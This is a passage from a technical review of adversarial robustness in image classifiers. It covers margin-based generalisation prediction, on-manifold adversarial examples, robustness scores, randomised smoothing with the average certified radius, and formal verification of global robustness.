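The theorems are too loose for real images, so researchers have tested directly whether distances to the boundary predict generalisation. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) trained 216 convolutional and 216 residual networks on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They varied width, learning rate and other settings to produce generalisation gaps from 1 to 75 percentage points.

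The researchers measured distances inside the networks as well as in input space. Each layer turns an image into a new list of numbers. They used the linear formula to estimate how far that list must move before the label changes, then divided this distance by the spread of the lists at that layer. Without this division, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 would change the distances without changing any labels. They summarised the distances at the input and at each of three hidden layers with five statistics, such as the median, and fitted a linear formula to predict the gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

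After a correction for the number of statistics, the formula accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the gap among the convolutional networks, 87 per cent among the CIFAR-10 residual networks and 97 per cent among the CIFAR-100 residual networks. An older estimate based only on input margins accounted for 42, 20 and 47 per cent. On networks left out of the fit, the older estimate did worse than guessing the average gap. In one comparison, a network with a test accuracy of 85.1 per cent had slightly smaller input margins than one with 55.2 per cent, which had trained on data with a fifth of the labels wrong.

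A large hidden-layer distance does not imply a large robustness radius, because a tiny change to the image may change the hidden-layer values a lot. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) therefore measured the distance to the boundary in input space, but only along combinations of the few directions in which the training images vary most, known as principal components. They kept between three and eight of the thousands of directions for each collection. This distance, the constrained margin, is never smaller than the ordinary margin, which allows every direction.

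They tested it on 550 trained networks, in eight groups, from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. For each network they averaged the distances over up to 5,000 correctly labelled training images, then compared the ranking of these averages with the ranking of test accuracies. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

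| Images | Ordinary margin | Constrained margin | First hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| SVHN | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10, without | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Flowers | −0.14 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Pets | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
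| Average | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Ranking networks by ordinary margin put about 62 per cent of pairs in the right order on average, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Ranking them by constrained margin put about 83 per cent in the right order. For flowers and Fashion-MNIST, networks with larger ordinary margins tended to be less accurate. The constrained margin predicted accuracy less well when Mouton and colleagues measured it along directions in which the images vary less, and for the CIFAR-10 group the correlation became negative. The boundary was also much closer in those directions, which suggests that the ordinary margin mostly measures distances along them.

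Constrained margins did worse than ordinary margins on one of the CINIC-10 groups. On CIFAR-10, the relationship between constrained margin and accuracy differed between networks with two convolutional layers and those with six, so two networks with the same margin could have different accuracies. After a broader set of experiments, Mouton (2024) concluded in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* that large input and hidden-layer distances often do not correlate strongly with accuracy on new data.

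### On and off the data manifold

A small example shows why the direction matters. Suppose each input is a pair (x₁, x₂), where x₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, x₂ is always 0 in the data, and the correct label is the sign of x₁. A classifier that predicts the sign of x₁ + kx₂ labels all the data correctly for any k. Its radius is |x₁|/√(1 + k²), so the input (0.5, 0) has a radius of 0.5 if k = 0 but only 0.05 if k = 10. Another classifier predicts the sign of x₁ − 0.2 and mislabels a tenth of the data, yet gives the same input a radius of 0.3. By the ordinary margin, it looks six times better at this input than the perfectly accurate classifier with k = 10.

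The line x₂ = 0 is a simple data manifold, a low-dimensional set containing every input the distribution produces. Stutz and colleagues tested how closely real networks match this example. They needed images with a known manifold, so they made a dataset called FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, resizing and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. For a given letter and typeface, a few numbers, such as the angle of rotation, determine each 28 by 28 pixel image. They also used EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (photographs of faces). They approximated the manifolds of these three datasets by training a separate image generator on each class.

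They compared two attacks. The regular attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The on-manifold attack changed the numbers that determine the image, also by up to 0.3, to produce, for example, the same letter at a slightly different angle. They ran the regular attack on 1,000 test images and the on-manifold attack on 2,500. They varied generalisation by training networks of the same type on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size.

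With more training images, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, because the distribution could have produced them and the network gets them wrong. The success rate of the regular attack barely changed as test error fell. A perturbation of 0.3 is so large that this rate may have had little room to vary, but on CelebA the average size of the perturbation that fooled the network also showed little relation to test error.

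The regular adversarial examples on FONTS left the manifold almost at right angles. When the researchers looked for the image on the manifold closest to each example, they nearly always recovered the original test image. Their explanation is that a well-trained network has a low, almost constant loss along the manifold. The loss then rises fastest at right angles to the manifold, so an attack that follows the steepest rise moves off it. The same happens with k = 10 in the example above, where the nearest boundary point to (0.5, 0) is about (0.495, −0.050).

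### What happens when training enlarges the radii

Adversarial training can enlarge radii and still lower accuracy because it mostly corrects the network's behaviour off the manifold, where ordinary test images never lie. In the example, it would reduce k from 10 towards 0, which enlarges every radius but corrects no errors on the data. Stutz and colleagues argue that a real network must learn to ignore seemingly random noise patterns as well as learn the classes, so it needs more examples to learn the classes equally well. On FONTS, adversarially trained networks needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match the accuracy of ordinary ones. More data cannot always restore the accuracy, since a fixed radius may also conflict with the correct labels or rule out useful but fragile features.

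The correlations between margins and accuracy do not show that larger margins cause higher accuracy. In von Berg and colleagues' experiments, network width could have raised both, and longer training enlarged margins after the network had already fitted the data. Training a network to have larger margins is a better test, and the results are mixed. Mouton and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and others that enlarged margins at the input and hidden layers without significantly improving test accuracy. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Sokolic and others in which maximising an approximate input margin did improve generalisation.

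The evidence for a causal effect is stronger for changes that stay on the manifold. When Stutz and colleagues trained networks with on-manifold adversarial examples, test accuracy rose considerably on FONTS, especially with few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and almost disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less accurate. Training on the rotations, shifts and other transformations that most confused the network restored the gain on both datasets. These networks were also more accurate than networks trained on random transformations of the same kinds, so the gain did not come only from more varied images.

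## How should robustness be scored when radii must differ between inputs?

A test set gives one radius per input, but people who compare classifiers usually want one number per classifier. The common choices are the mean and minimum radius. Both depend on which inputs the test set contains, because even a perfect classifier has some inputs near its boundary and others far away.

When the square is cut at x₁ = 0.5 and the inputs are uniform, the radii are uniform between 0 and 0.5. The smallest of 100 randomly drawn radii is about 0.005 on average, and the smallest of 10,000 is about 0.00005, so the minimum falls towards zero as the test set grows. If errors count as a radius of zero, a single misclassified input also makes the minimum zero. The mean of a random sample approaches 0.25 as the sample grows. But if all the test inputs come from within 0.1 of the cut, their mean radius is about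 0.05, although the classifier is the same.

Giraudon and colleagues therefore look for a score with three properties:

1. Monotony: if two classifiers are equally accurate and every correctly classified input is further from the boundary of one than of the other, the classifier with the larger distances scores at least as high.
2. Separability: if every correctly classified input lies on the boundary, the score is zero.
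3. Subset independence: the score does not depend on which samples from the dataset go into it.

The mean and the minimum are monotone and separable, but neither is independent of the subset.

Subset independence is not always desirable. If the inputs a system receives in use cluster near its boundary, an attacker can change more of its answers, and its score ought to be lower. The mean radius over a random sample of those inputs has a sampling error that shrinks as the sample grows. Subset independence is more useful when test sets come from different sources or contain an unusual share of hard inputs, because a difference in mean radius may then come from the images rather than the classifiers.

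### Dividing each radius by a measure of confidence

Giraudon and colleagues propose dividing each radius by a measure of how easy the classifier finds the input. They derive this measure for logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. With two classes, let s be the score in favour of the correct class, which is positive when the classifier is right. The probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The cross-entropy loss ℓ is minus the logarithm of this probability, so

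ℓ = log(1 + e^(−s)).

Solving for s gives s = −log(e^ℓ − 1), and the paper calls the right-hand side g(ℓ). By the linear formula, the L2 radius is s divided by the norm of the weights, here written β. For a correctly classified input, therefore,

radius = g(ℓ)/‖β‖.

In the earlier example with weights (3, 4), the two images have scores of 0.4 and 2.8 and radii of 0.08 and 0.56. Their losses are 0.513 and 0.059, and dividing each radius by g(ℓ) gives 0.2, or 1/‖β‖, for both.

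The difficulty-aware score is the average of this ratio over the test set:

(1/n) Σ rᵢ/g(ℓᵢ).

For two-class logistic regression, every correctly classified input contributes 1/‖β‖ to the score and every misclassified input contributes zero. The score is therefore the accuracy divided by ‖β‖, which is the same for all subsets with the same accuracy. Subsets of hard inputs usually still score lower because they contain more errors.

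The paper also describes the score as the expected radius when inputs are drawn with probability proportional to 1/g(ℓ), but that is a different quantity because probabilities must add up to one. For the two images above, this expected radius is 0.14, the harmonic mean of 0.08 and 0.56, so it depends on the sample. Only the plain average of the ratios has the independence from the sample that Giraudon and colleagues want.

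With K classes, the ratio is no longer constant. In the paper's proof, the radius lies between g(ℓ) and g(ℓ) + log(K − 1), each divided by the norm of the difference between two classes' weights. (The proposition prints these bounds the wrong way round.) The upper bound assumes that the rival class with the nearest boundary has the second-highest score. For ten classes, log 9 is about 2.2, so an input with g(ℓ) = 2 has an upper bound about twice its lower bound. There is no proof for deep networks, but Giraudon and colleagues argue from experiments that the radius grows roughly in proportion to g(ℓ).

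### Experiments with the difficulty-aware score

They trained a ten-class logistic regression on MNIST and measured the radii of 100 validation images. A linear function of g(ℓ) accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in these radii (R² = 0.93). They report a similar pattern, with some outliers, for LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and for ResNet18, a larger residual network, on CIFAR-10.

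The test of subset independence used 100 random images for each network, split into the 50 with the lowest loss and the 50 with the highest. Each score was calculated on both halves, and the difference between the two results was divided by their sum.

| Network | Easy-hard variation of the mean radius | Easy-hard variation of the difficulty-aware score |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| ResNet18 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

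For LeNet5, the mean radius was about 2.2 times as large on the easy images as on the hard ones. The difficulty-aware score differed by a factor of only 1.17, and it was higher on the hard images.

Giraudon and colleagues also compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one, using 60 images. The adversarially trained network's mean radius was about three times as large (7.1 against 2.4), and its difficulty-aware score was about six times as large (1.49 against 0.25).

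### Where the proposal fails

The difficulty-aware score depends on a classifier's confidence as well as its boundary. Doubling a two-class classifier's output scores leaves every label and radius unchanged, but it doubles g(ℓ) for every input and halves the difficulty-aware score. People routinely rescale a network's output scores to make its probabilities match its accuracy.

As a result, the score is not monotone. Take two points, (0, 0) with label A and (1, 0) with label B. A vertical boundary halfway between them gives both points a radius of 0.5, and a tilted boundary through the same midpoint gives both a radius of 0.45. If ‖β‖ is 2 for the vertical boundary and 1 for the tilted one, their difficulty-aware scores are 0.5 and 1, so the classifier with the smaller radii scores higher. Giraudon and colleagues say their score is monotone for any input weights. That is true when both classifiers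 use the same weights, but here each classifier's own losses set the weights.

The same dependence makes the adversarial training result hard to interpret. The mean radius tripled while the score rose sixfold. The extra factor of two can only come from changes in the losses or from larger gains on low-confidence images, so it isn't evidence of additional distance.

With more than two classes, the ratio can be negative for a correct answer. In general, g(ℓ) = log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. If a ten-class network gives the correct class 0.4 and every other class less than 0.1, it classifies the input correctly, but g(ℓ) is −0.41. Enlarging the radius of that input would lower the score. At q = 0.5, g(ℓ) is zero and the ratio is undefined. An input with a radius of 0.5 contributes 12.5 to the sum at q = 0.51 and −12.5 at q = 0.49, so a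 few such inputs can determine the average.

The measured radii are also doubtful. At each step, the researchers tried up to 5,000 random directions of a given length and halved the length if one of them changed the label, stopping at a precision of about 0.5. Random search overestimates radii in high dimensions. Near a flat boundary, the best of 5,000 random directions reaches the boundary at about 7.6 times the true radius on MNIST and about 15 times on CIFAR-10. If this factor were the same for every image, it would not affect the straight-line fit or the comparison of easy and hard halves. Near curved boundaries, however, it can differ between images and between networks. The samples of 60 and 100 images were also small.

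Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested the link between confidence and radius on a larger scale, using 32 adversarially trained networks and all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They estimated each image's radius with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point in L-infinity distance. For each network, they ranked the images by radius and by the difference between the top two scores.

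Kendall's rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, so the two rankings put roughly 84 to 93 per cent of image pairs in the same order. For the other two, it was 0.43 and 0.28. The network with 0.28 came from MMA, the margin-maximising method.

Confidence can therefore be used to find a network's most fragile images with little computation, at least for most adversarially trained networks. The difficulty-aware score, however, requires the radius to be proportional to g(ℓ), not merely to increase with it. Otherwise, the average ratio will still depend on the mix of easy and hard images.

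### Certified radii from random noise

Averages of radii have had more influence in randomised smoothing, a method that builds a new classifier from an existing one by adding noise. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this gives a certified radius. If the base classifier returns the most common label with probability p, and p is above ½, the smoothed classifier keeps that label under every L2 perturbation shorter than

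σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse Gaussian function introduced with the isoperimetric inequality. When the label is correct, p is the base classifier's accuracy on noisy copies of that input. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, the certified radius is 0.64.

To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that has probability p at the original input and loses the most when the input moves by δ. This worst case is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. After the move, its probability is

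Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Because a half-space reaches this limit, no larger radius follows from p alone. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may have a much smaller radius.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which counts how many of N noisy copies receive the most common label and derives a lower bound on p that holds with, say, 99.9 per cent confidence. If that bound is below ½, the classifier abstains.

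Even if all N copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/N) rather than 1, because a p slightly below 1 could have produced the same result. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies or 3.8σ with 100,000. Seferis and colleagues found that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies than usual commonly reduces the radius by about 20 per cent.

### The average certified radius

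The average certified radius is the mean of these radii over a test set, with wrong answers and abstentions counted as zero. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) trained networks directly for larger certified radii and used this average to compare them with earlier networks. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences. Ten of them adapted the base model and claimed a new record, and seven of those ten based the claim on the average alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

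Sun and colleagues object that the average favours easy inputs. If p rises from 0.99 to 0.999 for an image that the classifier already labels correctly, the certified radius computed from 100,000 copies grows from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ. An image for which p rises from 0 to 0.76 gains the same 0.7σ, since Φ⁻¹(0.76) is 0.71, but the classifier goes from always mislabelling that image to labelling it correctly with a certificate.

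This happens because the radius is zero until p passes ½, so raising p from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. Beyond ½, the radius grows increasingly fast, with a slope of about 2.5σ just above ½ and more than 1,000σ near 1. The formula is still correct, since 0.7σ is the same distance for both images. But in any mean of radii, extra distance on one input can offset the loss of a correct answer on another.

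A constant classifier is the extreme case. It classifies every input of one class correctly with p = 1, so its certified radius on those inputs grows without limit as the number of copies, N, increases. Sun and colleagues prove that its average certified radius can exceed any number. But the growth is so slow that, with ten equally common classes and σ = 1, it scores only 0.38 at 100,000 copies per image and would need about 10²⁴ to score 1.

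With two classes, the problem arises at realistic values of N. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that has p = 0.9 on every input, when the classes are equally common and σ = 1:

| Noisy copies per input | Average for the constant classifier | Average for the classifier with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers reverses twice, though neither classifier changes. At 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores 1.9, while the other classifier can score at most Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28. Yet the constant classifier misclassifies half of the inputs, and the smoothed version of the other makes no errors.

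### A record from neglecting hard inputs

Sun and colleagues then tried to raise the average by concentrating on easy images. They started from Gaussian training, which trains the base network on noisy copies. Partway through training, they discarded the CIFAR-10 training images on which p was below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5, and showed the network the remaining images more often if their certified radii were larger. They also replaced random noise with noise of the same length that an attack had adjusted to cause errors. The table compares the result with the previous best method and, for accuracy on unperturbed images, with Gaussian training.

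| σ | Training images kept | Previous best average | New average | Accuracy, Gaussian training | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.562 | 0.564 | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.757 | 0.760 | 68.7% | 59.3% |
| 1.0 | 58% | 0.815 | 0.844 | 51.5% | 42.0% |

The method set a record at every noise level, but only the record at σ = 1 is clear. At σ = 0.25, the average over three independent runs was 0.561, slightly below the previous best.

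The discarded images account for only part of the lost accuracy. At σ = 0.5, discarding alone lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, while the adjusted noise alone lowered it by 5.3 points. Discarding alone also raised the average from 0.562 to 0.627 and increased certified accuracy at every other radius in the comparison. At σ = 1, where the method discarded 42 per cent of the images, discarding alone lowered accuracy by 4.7 points.

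The five earlier methods in the comparison also had lower accuracy on unperturbed images than Gaussian training at every noise level, but these methods withstand larger perturbations. At σ = 0.5, the new method certifies 38.9 per cent of test images at a radius of 1, compared with 23.7 per cent for Gaussian training. The experiment shows that a higher average can hide a large loss at small radii, but it does not show that progress in smoothing was illusory, because someone who expects attacks of radius 1 may reasonably prefer the new method.

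Sun and colleagues propose instead reporting the distribution of p over the test set, estimated with about 100,000 copies of each image. One model counts as better only if, for every threshold from ½ to 1, it has a larger share of inputs with p above that threshold. Often neither of two models meets this condition. At σ = 0.5, their own record-setting network is the worst of those compared at thresholds below 0.75.

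The distribution also lets a user predict certified accuracy for fewer copies without running the model again. With 100,000 copies, the network for σ = 1 certifies 36.5 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5. With 100 copies and 99 per cent confidence, certifying an image at that radius requires a p of at least 0.81, and 31.6 per cent of the images meet that threshold.

When everyone uses the same N and confidence level, Sun and colleagues instead recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. Low noise usually gives better results at small radii and high noise at large ones. *CEAR* (2026), a recent paper on ensembles of smoothed networks, plots certified accuracy against radius for several noise levels. In one comparison, certified accuracy beyond a radius of 2 stays at about 25 per cent for the full version but falls to almost zero without the paper's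 training technique.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy at chosen radii and counts wrong answers and abstentions as failures. On this measure, a constant classifier cannot score above the most common class's share of the inputs, however large its radii. That share may be high in intrusion detection, so a constant classifier is still a useful baseline.

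### Reporting the whole curve

Certified accuracy, plotted against radius, is a lower bound on the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argue that this curve should be the standard way to compare classifiers. They found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one perturbation size.

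The choice of perturbation size can change which method ranks first. On CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues compared small networks from four robust training methods. At 1/255, adversarial training came first with a robust accuracy of 62 per cent, while a method that minimises a provable bound on the loss reached 57 per cent. At 8/255, adversarial training came last with 8 per cent, and the other method led with 27 per cent. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, some robustness curves changed slope near the perturbation size used in training. This may mean that training had pushed the decision boundary only just beyond that size, which could not be seen from a score at that size alone.

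The mean radius is the area under this curve. An input with a radius of 0.5 counts as robust at every size up to 0.5, so it adds 0.5 divided by the number of inputs to the area. Different curves can have the same area, so a high mean can hide many small radii, as in the earlier example with radii of 0.02 and 2.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured such curves for 30 robust models, using 1,000 images per model and attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. As the perturbation size varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models changed rank by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models changed by at least two under L-infinity. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a robust accuracy of 70 per cent on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.4 points and several models' scores differed by less than that. Rankings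 also depended on the norm. The best CIFAR-10 model under L-infinity ranked 16th of 20 under L2.

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing an arbitrary perturbation size. For each image, they take the largest radius that any model in the pool achieves, then draw the curve that a model with all of these radii would have. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this ideal curve. Since the denominator is the same for every model in the pool, the index ranks them in the same order as mean radius does. It therefore shares the mean's weakness. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show whether a model is robust to small or to large perturbations.

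The largest radius that any model in the pool achieves on an image could also serve as a measure of that image's difficulty. Dividing each image's radius by this value and averaging the ratios would adjust for hard images without using the model's own confidence. Doubling a model's scores would leave the result unchanged. The measure would still depend on the pool, and a model that wrongly keeps its label after the correct class has changed would make an image look easier than it is.

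The table sets out what each score leaves out.

| Score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Minimum radius | Every input except the worst |
| Mean radius, average certified radius or Defense Optimality Index | Whether a few large radii offset many small ones |
| Difficulty-aware score | The actual distances, since confidence also changes the score |
| Robust accuracy at one size | Everything at other sizes |
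| Robust accuracy at several sizes | What happens between and beyond them |
| Distribution of p in smoothing | Distances, until σ is given, and any robustness that p alone cannot prove |
| Full curve of robust accuracy | Which inputs fail, and robustness under other norms |

When the size of the expected attack is known, robust accuracy at that size is the most relevant score, and robust accuracy at a few nearby sizes shows how sensitive the result is to that choice. For comparing training methods in general, the full curve of robust accuracy against attack size is the best of these options, because readers can use it to calculate the mean radius or the robust accuracy at any size. Attacks give only an upper bound on this curve, so a certified curve, which gives a lower bound, is a useful addition where one is available.

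Even an exact curve does not show which small radii are avoidable. People still have to judge the altered images to determine that, as they did in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

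## What robustness can be required over the whole input space?

A robust accuracy curve covers only the inputs in a test set, but an attacker may submit others. Formal verification aims to prove that a network has some property on every input in its domain. No classifier that assigns two or more labels on a connected domain can have a fixed minimum robustness radius everywhere, so researchers have weakened the requirement. Some researchers exempt inputs on which the network has low confidence, and others let the classifier decline to answer near its decision boundary.

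### Exempting low-confidence inputs

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define confidence as the highest score minus the second-highest. A network is δ-globally robust for a class if no permitted perturbation changes the label of any input that the network assigns to that class with a confidence of at least δ. They look for the smallest δ for which this holds, because a smaller δ exempts fewer inputs.

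Suppose again that the square is cut at x₁ = 0.5, that the score for B minus the score for A is 4(x₁ − 0.5), and that an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1. An input at x₁ = 0.6 has a confidence of 0.4, and the attacker can move it to 0.5, where the scores tie. The smallest valid δ is therefore 0.4 (plus the smallest step the computer can represent, because a tie counts as a failure). This exempts exactly the inputs within 0.1 of the boundary, which are 20 per cent of the square.

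The match is exact only because confidence rises at the same rate everywhere. If the score difference were (4 + 16x₂)(x₁ − 0.5) instead, every label and radius would stay the same, but the input (0.6, 1) would have a confidence of 2, so δ would have to rise to 2. That would exempt about 40 per cent of the square, including the input (0.95, 0), which has a radius of 0.45 but would have a confidence of only 1.8. A single δ has to be high enough for the most confident input that fails, so it can also exempt robust inputs where confidence rises more slowly.

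### Finding the smallest δ

Standard solvers don't accept a condition that must hold for every input and every perturbation. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore search for the highest confidence at which some permitted perturbation still changes the label. The smallest valid δ is the next number above that confidence that the computer can represent.

Their program, VHAGaR, describes the network twice, once for the original input and once for the perturbed one. Each ReLU in each copy needs a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on δ. It can raise the lower bound to the confidence of any failing input it finds, and it can lower the upper bound to any confidence above which it has proved that no input fails. A user can stop the solver at any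 time and still have a valid range for δ.

VHAGaR speeds up the search in two ways. First, it looks for neurons whose values in the two copies must be related. For example, if the perturbation blackens one pixel, any first-layer neuron that doesn't receive that pixel has the same value in both copies, so one variable can serve for both. Second, it runs an attack that adjusts thousands of inputs and their perturbations together, looking for a confident input that fails, which gives the solver a good lower bound at the start.

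The tests used image networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons and a limit of three hours per run. The average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an earlier verifier that the researchers adapted to the task. On average, Marabou's upper bounds exceeded the highest confidence the network can reach for the class, so they generally ruled nothing out.

Even if δ is known precisely, it may be too high to be useful. The table gives results for L-infinity perturbations as percentages of the highest reachable confidence, averaged over classes or pairs of classes.

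| Network | Perturbation | Bounds on the smallest δ | Highest confidence on any image in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons, adversarially trained | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
| MNIST, 100 neurons, adversarially trained | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% |

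For both smaller MNIST networks, δ at a perturbation of 0.1 is higher than the network's confidence on any real digit, so going by these averages, the guarantee covers no real digits. Each δ also applies only to changes from one class to one other, so protecting a class against all nine others requires the largest of its nine values.

Images outside the dataset account for much of the size of δ. For the 100-neuron network at 0.1, the most confident failure the researchers found among 70,000 dataset images had a confidence of 42 per cent, about half of δ. The requirement covers every permitted combination of pixel values, including static, and Salvatore and colleagues found that networks can assign high confidence to images that look like noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept the inclusion of meaningless images because there is generally no formal description of the meaningful ones.

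Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) try to supply such a description in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They use a probabilistic program to generate inputs. An expert designs the program's structure, and its parameters come from training examples. They draw random inputs from the program to estimate what share of the inputs it generates fail. They rely on Hoeffding's inequality, by which about 26,500 inputs give an estimate within one percentage point of the true share with 99 per cent confidence.

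This estimate covers only the inputs the generator produces. Li and colleagues also let an input pass if fewer than a user-chosen share of the perturbations around it cause a failure. In high dimensions, random perturbations rarely change the label even when the boundary is close, so an input can pass and still be easy to attack unless the threshold is extremely small.

### One confident input or two

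*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) measures confidence as the probability the network assigns to its top class. If this probability is above a threshold at one input, the network must give the same label to every input within the tolerance, however low its confidence there.

Networks compute these probabilities with the softmax function, which the underlying verifier can't process, so the researchers approximate it with straight-line pieces. The error can reach about 0.17 with three classes and 0.5 with ten. To certify a three-class network at a threshold of 0.9, they must therefore prove the property for the approximation at 0.73. The proof also requires an approximate confidence above 0.5, so they could not certify a ten-class network at any threshold below 1.

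They tested networks with up to 50 neurons on tables of personal data. For a network that rates loan applicants as good or bad risks, they found failures at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. Three other networks passed at every threshold above 0.5, but this isn't necessarily a good sign. Two of them have only two classes, so their confidence is above 0.5 everywhere except at a tie. If the property holds down to 0.5 for these two, the halving proof implies that the numerical features never change the label.

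*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, June 2026) argues that the earlier, one-sided requirement is often too strict. Suppose a network is 95 per cent confident that a picture shows a dog, and a small change to the picture makes it 60 per cent confident that it shows a cat. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the one-sided requirement forbids this. The paper's symmetric version allows it, because it forbids different labels for two nearby inputs only when both confidences are above the threshold. The reasoning is that a system could pass every prediction below 80 per cent confidence to a person.

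In the square with score difference 4(x₁ − 0.5), the symmetric version lowers the smallest valid δ from 0.4 to 0.2, which halves the width of the exempt band. Inputs with confidence above 0.2 have x₁ above 0.55 or below 0.45, and an attacker can't move an input from one of these groups to the other. An attacker can still change the label by moving an input from x₁ = 0.56 to 0.46, but the confidence there is only 0.16. The symmetric version therefore stops an attacker from replacing one confident answer with another, but not from forcing a manual review.

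Their program, TwoSafe, follows two copies of the input through the network together. If an input number ranges from 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, both copies start at 0.5, move together by up to 0.45, and then move separately by up to 0.05 each. This keeps both between 0 and 1 and within 0.1 of each other. At every layer, TwoSafe computes a set that contains all possible values of each copy, and another that contains all possible differences between them. Tracking the difference directly gives tighter bounds than subtracting one copy's set from the other's. If the final sets contain no forbidden pair, the property holds. If they might contain one, TwoSafe splits the starting set and tries again, for up to two hours.

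The table shows the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved each version, out of those tested between 0.6 and 0.99.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Tolerance | One-sided | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
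| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The 2024 tool proved neither version on any of these networks. It ran out of time or memory, or reported failures that were not real. But the tolerances are small. For the activity network, 0.01 is 1/200 of each sensor's range, while the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation is about six times as large a fraction of the pixel range. The ACAS Xu proof also covers only a chosen box of inputs, not every possible flight situation.

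The lack of a proof at a lower threshold usually means only that TwoSafe ran out of time or memory. The exception is the activity network at a tolerance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, where TwoSafe found two nearby inputs that violate both versions because they have different labels and confidences above 0.6.

If no input reaches the threshold, the guarantee is empty. TwoSafe's quick check found sufficiently confident inputs for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu results may be empty. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) addressed the same problem in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*. They studied small networks built from logic gates, for which a solver can decide the one-sided property exactly. When they tested whether changing an attribute such as ethnicity could change the label, they confirmed that at least one input reached each threshold they found. One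 such input shows that the guarantee isn't empty, but the guarantee may still cover very few of the inputs that occur in practice.

### Rescaling the confidence

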